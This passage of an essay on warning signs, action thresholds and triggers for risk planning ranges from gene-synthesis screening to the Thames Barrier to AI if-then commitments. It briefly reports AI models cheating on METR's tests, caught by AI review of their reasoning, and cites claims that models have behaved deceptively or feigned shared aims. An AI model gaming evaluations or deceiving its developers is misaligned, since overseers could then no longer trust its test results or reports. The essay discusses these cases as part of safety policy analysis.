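Data from real work partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A horizon calculated from these figures would probably be between two and three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI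 can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

Even so, the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% since March, so Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. Both measures show rapid progress and differ mainly on how far it has gone. A planner worried about AI taking over research could reasonably use METR's measure to see that change is coming and records of real work to judge how close it is.

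#### Gaming

A measure can mislead by saturating, so that it stays still while the world changes, or by being gamed, so that it rises without much change in what it was supposed to represent. Gaming becomes more likely once people have something to gain from the score. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed to beat one another's time-horizon scores and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to keep the curve rising.

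This needn't involve dishonesty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked on these subjects partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to training. The improvement is real, but it may be smaller in subjects where answers are harder to check. Someone who treated programming scores as a sign of general ability could raise the alarm too early.

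AI systems can also cheat on the tests used to measure them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Without that review, some of those cases might have counted as successes.

Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some test questions secret and replacing them often, which makes the tests harder to game. They also advise combining several imperfect signals rather than searching for one definitive measure. This works best if the signals would fail for different reasons. Three programming benchmarks could all rise because companies had trained their models for programming. Combining one programming benchmark with a record of how much real work AI completes unaided and a survey of researchers makes it less likely that all three will mislead in the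 same direction at once.

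## How strong a sign must be and how long to wait

Once a sign has changed the probability of an unwanted future, a planner has to decide whether to act. The decision depends on the expense and other downsides of responding, how much good a response would do, and what the planner could learn by waiting.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of the unwanted future, L the harm it would do, c the cost of acting, and e the fraction of the probability that acting removes. Without action, the expected harm is p × L. Acting removes a fraction e of that harm, so it is worth its cost when

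e × p × L > c, or p > c / (e × L)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the *action threshold*, the probability of an unwanted future above which acting is worth its cost. For the gene-synthesis screening programme, L is 100 units, c is 4 and e is 0.3, so the threshold is 4/30, or about 13%.

Doubling the cost of the programme or halving its effect would raise the threshold to 27%, while doubling the harm would lower it to 7%. If the programme removed only 3% of the risk, the threshold would be 133%, so the programme wouldn't be worth 4 units even if the unwanted future were certain.

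Different responses to the same danger have different thresholds. A medical stockpile that cost 10 units and halved the damage would have a threshold of 20%. A planner who put the risk at 15% should therefore pay for screening but not for the stockpile.

The threshold of 13.3%, or odds of 2 to 13, also determines how strong a sign must be. A planner who starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, needs a sign with a likelihood ratio of about 3 to pass the threshold, and one who starts at 1% needs a ratio of about 15. In the main example the planner starts at 20%, which already justifies acting. The sign is still useful there because its absence would lower the probability to 10.5%, and the programme would no longer be worth its cost.

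### Why a low threshold brings false alarms

If a planner acts whenever the risk reaches 14%, about 86 of every 100 alarms at that threshold will be false. The policy is still worthwhile, because the programme saves an average of 30 units in each of the other 14 cases, or 420 in total, while running it 100 times costs 400.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses, where the danger was real and nobody acted. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates this trade-off for Atlantic hurricanes, using a model based on past storm tracks. If officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%.

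False alarms can also have costs of their own. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, designed a system that releases humanitarian money when a flood forecast reaches a set probability. They include an extra cost for acting in vain, since somebody may have to return supplies to a warehouse or repair a damaged reputation. If this extra cost is d, the threshold becomes

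p > (c + d) / (e × L + d)

If a needless screening programme also damaged the government's credibility, a further loss of 2 units, the threshold would rise from 13% to 19%. The programme would still be worthwhile at a risk of 20%, but only just.

Lost credibility can also make later warnings less effective. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled forecasters whose users comply less often when false alarms are more common, and found that they can do better with a higher warning threshold than the simple calculation recommends. The benefit is greatest when forecasters can often be highly confident and their users are moderately intolerant of false alarms.

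Another solution is to use cheaper responses for weaker signs. British emergency responders said that raising awareness was the only feasible action if fewer than 70% of alerts were correct. In one trial, floods followed only 9 of 36 advisories (25%). A government that put the risk from gene-synthesis machines at 8% couldn't justify the full programme, but it could require manufacturers to report which models include screening. If this requirement cost 0.3 units and removed a twentieth of the risk, it would be justified at any risk above 6%.

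### What waiting is worth

At a risk of 20%, acting now has a positive expected value:

0.20 × 30 − 4 = 2 units

But a planner could instead wait to see whether a major manufacturer launches a machine without screening. By the earlier calculation, this sign has a 24% chance of appearing and would raise the risk to 50%. If the programme remains equally effective, waiting and acting only if the sign appears is worth

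0.24 × (0.50 × 30 − 4) = 2.64 units

Waiting saves the 4-unit cost in the 76% of cases without the sign, an average saving of 3.04 units. It also leaves the world unprotected when the unwanted future arrives without the sign, an average loss of 2.4 units. Waiting therefore gains 0.64 units on average.

All of this gain comes from the chance that the planner will change their mind. If observers miss half of all launches, the risk stays above the threshold even when they report none, so the government should run the programme either way and waiting is worth nothing. Running the programme only if a launch is reported would be worse, with a value of 1.32 units.

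Delay usually makes a response less effective as well. More machines are already in use by the time the sign appears, and adding screening to them is harder than building it in. Waiting is worth the same as acting now when

0.24 × (0.50 × 100 × e − 4) = 2

which gives an e of about 0.25. If delay reduces the programme's effect from 30% of the risk to less than about 25%, the government should act now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the same principle for businesses: a firm should commit to an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

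The usual rule for hurricane preparation is to protect a building or ship if the cost is less than the probability of a strike times the loss. *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts* (Regnier and Harr) replaces this one-time choice with a choice every six hours between protecting and waiting. As the storm approaches, protection gets more expensive but the forecasts improve, so the paper's rule is to protect only if the expected loss exceeds the cost by more than the value of waiting. For examples at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) estimates that allowing for future forecasts reduces expected costs by up to 8% compared with repeatedly applying the usual rule.

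A planner can also make waiting safer by learning to respond faster. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) finds that in some regions, for decisions that must be made 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction in the time needed can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. The same applies to slower dangers. Suppose that after a delay the screening programme would cut the risk by only 22% instead of 30%, so that waiting is worth only 1.68 units. If the government could preserve the full 30% by spending 0.3 units now on writing the software and drafting the rules, waiting would be worth 2.34 units and again be better than acting now.

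### Which step is irreversible

Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying decisions about nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached similar conclusions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If the authorities waited, they could still build the road later, but they couldn't bring back an old forest once it was cleared.

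Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the road now brings 1 unit of benefit in the first ten years. After that, there is a 60% chance that the road will be worth 10 units more than the forest and a 40% chance that it will be worth 10 units less. Building now is therefore worth 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 units on average. If the authorities will know in ten years which is worth more, they can wait and build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units. An analyst who works only with averages would value building in ten years at 6 − 4 = 2 units, and would therefore build now.

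The difference between 6 and 2 is what Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*. In general, it is

E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E is the average over everything the planner might learn. The first term chooses after learning and the second chooses before. This difference can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and make the same choice as before. For the screening programme it is 2.64 − 2 = 0.64 units, if delay doesn't reduce the programme's effect.

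An irreversible step can still be the right choice. If the road brought 5 units in the first ten years instead of 1, building now would be worth 7 units, more than waiting would be. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher making this point to a critic who had confused the value of information with the whole case for preservation.

Waiting has this value only if the planner learns something in the meantime and remains free to act on it (Fisher, 1997, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*). A government that postpones a decision without monitoring anything learns nothing, and one that watches closely may still lose its freedom to act if manufacturers meanwhile sell thousands of machines it can't recall.

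There is some evidence that people reason this way. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports an experiment in which people who expected more information before a later choice took less irreversible positions at first, as Henry's theory predicts. Laboratory choices are only indirect evidence about governments, though.

Sometimes the planner can learn only by acting. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. This strengthens the case for acting now, though perhaps on a small scale. They think such cases are less common with environmental harm, which biologists can often study without developing the land. A new technology may be more like the oil, because some of its effects appear only when people use it. A government unsure whether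 screening works could try it in a few laboratories before deciding on the whole programme.

#### Protection can be irreversible too

Waiting seems like the cautious choice in the forest example, but acting is the cautious choice in the screening example. Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that environmental policy usually involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to reduce pollution if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait.

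Pindyck links each kind of irreversibility to the news that would cause regret. If a pollutant stays in the air for decades, the news that it is worse than expected comes too late to help. If the pollutant disappears quickly but the equipment to control it lasts for decades, a company will regret buying the equipment if the pollutant turns out to be less harmful than expected. A planner can therefore ask which discovery would leave them stuck, and how likely it is.

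Money spent on screening gene synthesis can't be recovered if the unwanted future never comes, but machines sold without screening are hard to recall if it does. Neither irreversibility automatically matters more. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. But that is a general tendency, and it would be a poor reason to wait if the risk were a species' extinction or a deadly virus.

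"Irreversible" is also a vague word. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forward. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much an effect would fade by itself and how much of it people could undo. A planner should estimate how hard it would be to undo each choice. Inspectors could probably find and modify most of the unscreened machines if 50 were in use, but probably not if 50,000 were.

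### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the same conflict in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In the screening example, the planner's estimate of p improves with time while e falls.

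Collingridge's answer to this problem was to choose technologies and policies that let people discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. He assumed that people will make mistakes, and he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its *control cost*. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out to be wrong. He also favoured keeping several technologies available, and many small units over a few large ones.

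This flexibility can cost more, because large installations are often cheaper per unit, but Collingridge argued that they are very expensive to correct. He looked for long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from standard parts, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

His advice can change the choice between acting and waiting. Suppose the government leases the screening equipment, and can recover 3.5 of its 4 units by cancelling the programme if the sign doesn't appear. Acting now and keeping that option is worth

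0.24 × 11 − 0.76 × 0.5 = 2.26 units

compared with 2 units for a programme that it can't cancel. Waiting is then the better choice only if delay leaves the programme's effect above about 27% of the risk, instead of 25%. The easier it is to reverse a precaution, the earlier a planner can afford to take it.

Some critics think Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply, as if people could intervene only at the start, in ignorance, or at the end, when it is too late. Researchers, users and outside experts can also work out what a technology should do while they are developing it. This makes the dilemma less severe for something like software that developers revise every month, but it helps less with a dam. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have influence over it, but didn't explain how to identify them or how to give them power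 against large companies and governments.

Collingridge's preference for small steps also conflicts with problems that need large and rapid change, such as climate change. Genus and Stirling reply that small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that the conflict remains. The conflict is worse when a mistake can't be undone, as with a pandemic, than when a country can replace what failed, such as a disappointing irrigation scheme. Collingridge's advice is therefore more useful for choosing among precautions than for deciding how much risk of an irreversible disaster to accept while learning.

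### Preparing too early or too late

Many people conclude from such disasters that it is better to prepare too early than too late. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides of this argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. Governments that prepare in the 2020s will have paid early for technical experts and ways to test AI systems if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, but those would still be useful, so preparing too early seems to waste little money.

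But preparing too early has drawbacks. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones. Complicated rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and restrictions on open-source software could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules could also interfere with defensive uses of AI, or discourage research that would have succeeded, a loss nobody would ever know about. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because they appear slowly and are spread across many people, while a disaster that follows a failure to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone.

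Overlooking such costs can reverse a decision. Suppose the screening programme also delays legitimate medical research, an uncounted cost of 3 units. The programme's total cost is then 7 units and its threshold is 23%, so the government shouldn't adopt it at a risk of 20%. Overlooked effects can also be benefits. If the programme trained inspectors whose other work was worth 2 units whatever happened, its net cost would be 2 units and its threshold 7%.

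Even when the asymmetry is real, it justifies a low threshold, not a threshold of zero. Suppose a government faces 20 separate dangers like the gene-synthesis one, each with a probability of 5%. A programme to prevent each one costs 4 units and saves 1.5 on average. Someone could defend every programme by pointing to the 100 units of harm it might prevent, but together the programmes would cost 80 units and save an average of 30. Sarma and colleagues also object that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

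Collingridge described a case in which this kind of caution produced evidence that seemed to support it. Electricity planners thought a shortage would be much worse than a surplus, so they assumed generous growth in demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecasts. This "hedging circle", as he called it, made building more power stations look safer than relying on energy efficiency or smaller, decentralised supplies, and it hid the cost of building too much.

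The asymmetry argument is much stronger for some precautions than for others. Technical expertise and monitoring systems are useful in many futures and take years to build, so there is a good case for starting early. A strict rule based on AGI arriving by 2030 would be harder to justify if AGI didn't arrive by then. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend different timing for different policies. They would base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, without waiting for companies to release the systems widely. Governments could wait for actual job losses before helping workers, but they would need to build the benefit and retraining systems beforehand. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of these preparations won't be ready in time.

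Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) discuss, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The threshold calculation doesn't require certainty either. But the principle leaves the hardest question open, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some estimate of the probability and the harm.

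### When nobody can estimate the numbers

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) describes the difficulty of estimating losses as a well-known limitation of this kind of analysis, even for floods and droughts, which happen repeatedly. For a new technology or a change in the climate, there may be no comparable losses on which to base an estimate.

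Pindyck's main concern is a tipping point whose position is unknown. Suppose warming of 2 degrees would do 5 units of harm, 3 degrees would do 10, and 4 degrees would do 100. If 2 and 4 degrees are equally likely, the expected harm is 52.5 units, but a planner who used the average warming of 3 degrees would plan for only 10 units. Averaging the harm requires knowing roughly where it starts to rise steeply, and Pindyck found that researchers could hardly quantify this for climate change. He thought this uncertainty suggested earlier and stronger action, but saw no good way to determine how much earlier or stronger.

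When a harm is far in the future, the threshold also depends on the discount rate, which converts future costs and benefits into present ones. Pindyck calculates that a benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a rate of 2% and $14 at 4%. If the 100 units of harm from gene synthesis were 50 years away, the threshold for spending 4 units now would be 36% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one. Economists disagree about which rate is right, and warning signs can't resolve that disagreement.

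Extreme harms cause the opposite difficulty. If the unwanted future would do a million units of harm, the threshold for the screening programme falls to about 1 in 75,000. The programme is then worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 50,000 but not at 1 in 100,000, and nobody can reliably tell those two apart, so almost any frightening story could justify almost any expense.

Collingridge objected to combining such guesses into a single probability because doing so hides how little is known. The objection is fair when a planner reports 20% and forgets that it could as easily have been 5% or 40%. But people who refuse to use numbers still have to choose, and they still make assumptions about what is likely. A planner can instead keep the whole range and look for a choice that does reasonably well across it, as in Robust Decision Making, described earlier.

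The table does this for three versions of screening. Its figures are net gains in units. The smaller programme removes 15% of the risk and costs 1.2 units. Waiting means adopting the full programme only if the sign appears, and by then it removes 25% of the risk instead of 30%.

| Choice | Risk is 5% | Risk is 20% | Risk is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full programme now | −2.5 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
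| Smaller programme now | −0.45 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Wait for the sign | 0.06 | 2.04 | 4.68 |

At the estimated risk of 20%, the three choices are almost equally good, but they differ more across the rest of the range. Waiting is the only choice that never makes a loss, but if the risk is really 40%, it achieves 3.3 units less than acting now. The full programme has the smallest worst-case regret, since it never falls more than about 2.6 units short of what the best choice would have achieved.

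So "robust" can mean different things, and the planner has to decide whether it is worse to waste money or to miss a chance to prevent harm. The best choice also depends on the range of risks considered. If the risk could be at most 20% rather than 40%, waiting would be best in both remaining columns. The planner no longer needs an exact probability, but still has to defend the limits of the range.

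## Deciding in advance what a sign will set off

A planner can choose a good sign, work out the action threshold and still do nothing when the sign appears. Suppose a government puts the risk from gene-synthesis machines at only 5%. By the earlier estimates, the launch of a machine without screening would raise that figure to about 17%, above the action threshold of 13%.

When a launch happens, the manufacturer explains that its machine makes only short sequences, the finance ministry is looking for savings, and someone suggests that the chance of an innocent launch was always nearer 30% than 15%. That halves the likelihood ratio, so the risk comes out at 9.5% and the programme doesn't go ahead. The new figure may be right, but unlike the first estimate, it was made by officials who knew which answer would save them trouble.

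Preparation also takes time. A government that starts drafting rules on the day of the launch may not finish them until thousands of machines are in use. Both problems are reasons to use a *trigger*, a sign that a planner has tied in advance to a stated response or review.

### Assumption-Based Planning

In the late 1980s, the US Army tried to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead in an exercise called Army 21. It had been extrapolating trends, which are a poor guide in very uncertain times. RAND developed an alternative in which planners start from an existing plan and identify what has to be true for it to work. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method's five steps.

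The first step is to find the important assumptions, which are those that would force significant changes to the plan if they were false. The Army's draft doctrine assumed that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces, but this wasn't an important assumption, because the doctrine would need little change if the Army fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the doctrine would have serious problems if they weren't. The researchers found 23 assumptions by reading the documents and interviewing the people who wrote them. The documents stated 15 of these and left the other eight implicit, including the one about long-range weapons.

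The second step is to find which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the planning period. RAND asked 16 experts, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. They could ask only ten yes-or-no questions about the new world to work out what the Army was now for. They asked, for example, whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield and whether the United Nations had a capable military force. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and important, without anyone having to predict them. The researchers then matched these changes to the assumptions they would break and chose four pairs to study.

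The next step is to identify warning signs, which Dewar and colleagues call signposts. One signpost for the long-range weapons was a demonstration of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. New weapons usually take a known time to get from demonstration to the field, so planners could also use this sign to estimate roughly when the technology would be fielded. Another vulnerable assumption was that the Army would keep its primary role in maintaining global stability. The researchers found no single event that would clearly show this assumption failing. One United Nations peacekeeping mission would prove little, and even seven in a row might be ambiguous, so planners have to decide which collection of events would count as a signpost.

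The last two steps are to define shaping actions, which steer by making an assumption more or less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar gives the example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance whether their car would be free is a hedging action.

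For the long-range weapons, the main shaping action was to spend enough on research to overcome an enemy's countermeasures. Hedging takes more work, because planners have to redo the plan as if the assumption had already failed. At an Army workshop, participants imagined a world in which the United Nations and regional armies had taken over most peacekeeping. They redesigned the Army around a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home, and a group of active-duty soldiers to train the reserves. Although this world broke an assumption in the plan, they preferred it to the existing one, so they listed shaping actions to bring it about.

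#### Shell and the Soviet Union

Dewar and colleagues find the same steps in Shell's planning for a multibillion-dollar platform at the Troll gas field, off Norway. The case for the platform assumed that gas prices would stay high. They were high partly because European countries had informally agreed to let the Soviet Union supply no more than 35% of their market. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union reformed, relations improved and cheap Soviet gas brought prices down.

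They looked for people who might lead such a reform, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Meanwhile, Shell had hedged by working to cut the platform's cost and refusing to overpay for oil fields or other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

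This account comes from Peter Schwartz of GBN, who sold scenario planning, so it should be read with some caution. But the hedges didn't depend on the scenario being right. Cutting the cost of the platform would have saved money even if the Soviet Union had never changed.

#### What has to happen before the sign

An organisation can't act on every vulnerable assumption at once, so Dewar and colleagues offer a short test for each action:

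- If there will be a warning that the assumption is failing, will it come early enough to complete the action?
- If there will be no warning, can the organisation complete the action quickly enough after the assumption fails?

If the answer to the relevant question is yes, the action can wait. Otherwise, the organisation should consider acting now.

A trigger works best for the last, quick part of a response. In the gene-synthesis example, suppose thousands of machines are in use 12 months after the first one without screening is launched. Writing the screening software takes 18 months and passing a law takes two years, so work on both has to start before any sign appears. Once both are in place, ordering manufacturers to use the software takes three months, so the order can wait for the launch.

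Preparing for a danger can also undermine efforts to steer away from it. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away would give you a head start if the animal attacked, but it could also provoke the attack. Similarly, a government that publicly stockpiles medicines for an outbreak caused by unscreened machines might lead manufacturers to think it has given up on screening.

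The method mostly treats failures one at a time. Ten vulnerable assumptions could fail in 1,023 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues recommend studying a combination only when there is a clear reason to expect the failures to have special effects together. This is practical, but planners could miss a disastrous combination of failures that would each be harmless alone.

There is little evidence on whether the method improves results. Dewar and colleagues say that nobody could prove that it does in the short term, and that following one plan for many years wouldn't prove it either without a competing plan for comparison. Their test is whether planners find the method useful. Dewar's book describes a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished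 that work. Dewar writes that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

### Counting back from the date a defence will fail

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for protecting London from flooding uses triggers for a slow and measurable danger. Its most important structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The gates close when a high tide or storm would send water over the walls upstream. The Barrier is part of a system that protects 1.42 million people.

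The government's Environment Agency expects that by 2070 the Thames Barrier will no longer give enough protection against storm tides. The agency has seven options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier, and one of them has to be working by then. According to a case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024), a major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets 2040 as the deadline for choosing an option, 30 years before it has to be working.

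The calculation is simple, but the answer can change quickly. With invented numbers, suppose a barrier can cope with another 400 millimetres of sea-level rise, the sea is rising by 8 millimetres a year, and a replacement takes 30 years:

years left to decide = 400 / 8 − 30 = 20

If the sea starts rising by 12 millimetres a year, the barrier will last about 33 years instead of 50, leaving only about three years to make the decision. Making the sea rise one and a half times as fast cuts the time left to decide by more than four-fifths.

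#### What the agency watches

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, tracks ten indicators, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, how often the Barrier closes, and the number of people and buildings at risk. Average sea level at Southend, near the river's mouth, rose about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

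The agency wants to keep Barrier closures below an average of 50 a year, because frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and disrupt shipping. A trigger based on a single year would have produced a false alarm in the year to mid-2014, when the Barrier closed 50 times. It had closed more than ten times in only two earlier years, and by 2020 there was still no statistically significant upward trend. Because closures vary so much, the agency uses the projected height of ordinary spring tides, which changes more steadily, to predict when the average will reach 50.

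When sea-level projections change, the agency can move the deadlines for raising the defences, but it keeps the required heights. Engineers and landowners therefore know what they will have to build, even if they don't know exactly when. If the projections rise a great deal, the agency can also switch to a different set of measures.

#### What changed in 2023

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought two important deadlines forward.

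| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The two deadlines seem to have moved for different reasons. The 2021 review warned that the upstream walls might need raising sooner because the agency was using higher estimates of future sea-level rise and current spring tides. The Barrier still needs an upgrade or replacement by 2070, but the agency brought the decision about it forward by ten years to allow enough time for planning and approval. Planners therefore need to track how long their own work takes as well as how the danger is changing. The agency also increased the planning time for the downstream defences from five years to between 10 and 15, so work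 toward the 2040 deadline has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

The 2012 plan had two preferred options for the Barrier. The update found that the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency is keeping them all open and will reassess them by 2030. Keeping them open means the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one.

Other people also have to meet the deadlines, because the agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length. In much of London, an 1879 law lets it repair neglected defences and charge the owners, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work.

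The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. These reviews can be late. The update due in 2022 came out in April 2023, and a summary of the monitoring review due in 2025 appeared on the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page in August 2026. At recent rates, the sea rises less than half a centimetre a year, so such delays do little harm. AI changes much faster. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then when a review is a year late, models will be able to complete software tasks about ten times as long as they could when it was due.

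### If-then commitments for AI

In AI, the best-known triggers are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, helped to popularise them. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place and will delay deployment if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024).

These commitments don't require people to agree about when the danger will arrive. As the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out, they only have to agree that certain situations would call for certain safeguards. Someone who thinks a capability is 30 years away can accept the same commitment as someone who expects it next year. But they may still disagree about how much to spend on preparing the safeguards, which won't be ready when needed unless someone prepares them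 in advance.

By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they intended to have one by a summit in France in 2025. Under such a framework, a developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests new models for them, and states what safeguards each would require. The safeguards apply once a model has the capability, rather than when it is released commercially, because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Someone might steal it before its release, for example.

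#### Anthropic's first activation

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it couldn't rule it out the way it had for earlier models. It therefore made the model harder to steal and added filters against a narrow range of weapons-related requests.

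This is a sensible design for a trigger. If Anthropic had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, the safeguards might have come too late, whereas a false alarm would have meant some extra security and some wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic had also prepared the safeguards in advance. But activating them tested only the easier part of the commitment, because Anthropic could still release its model.

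#### Dropping the commitment to pause

The harder part was a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't good enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

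Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change was understandable, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment raising the alarm. In November 2026 a harsher statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), it accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited the February decision.

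Anthropic's argument about competitors could be right. Suppose its next model would add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). If a pause avoided those 2 points but sent customers and investment to a rival that then added 3, the pause would increase overall risk. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. A commitment to pause if the other leading developers also pause would avoid this problem, although someone would have to check that they all did.

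The critics have a good point that outsiders can't rely much on a commitment a company can withdraw when keeping it would hurt its business. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original commitment, so competition was a foreseeable reason for abandoning it. Anthropic did delay training a model in November 2026, but it made that decision at the time and could have decided otherwise. If a trigger is supposed to bind a company against its own interests, someone outside the company probably needs the power to enforce it.

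### Milestones without a response

Sarma and colleagues object more generally to automatic triggers, or "trip wires", in a RAND report drafted mostly by language models. AI systems have passed professional examinations, mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and gained users extraordinarily quickly. Each of these would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but none led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because dangerous thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. They would use signs to organise continuing assessment, without committing to particular responses.

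A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar history. It describes commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now done such things, or nearly done them, so companies should pause as if they had made those commitments.

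The record partly supports each side. A planner in 2020 might have treated a model passing a law exam as a sign that AI was about to replace lawyers, and would have been wrong to act on it automatically. But the reason for worrying about deception still applies after a model has deceived someone. If developers can't trust what a model tells them, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it is safe.

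Planners could make such disputes easier to settle by writing down, when they choose each sign, why it matters. The written reason helps to distinguish a badly chosen threshold from a loss of nerve. If the reason turns out to be wrong, planners can drop the trigger and explain why. They don't have a good excuse for dropping it just because the sign now seems less alarming, while the reason still holds.

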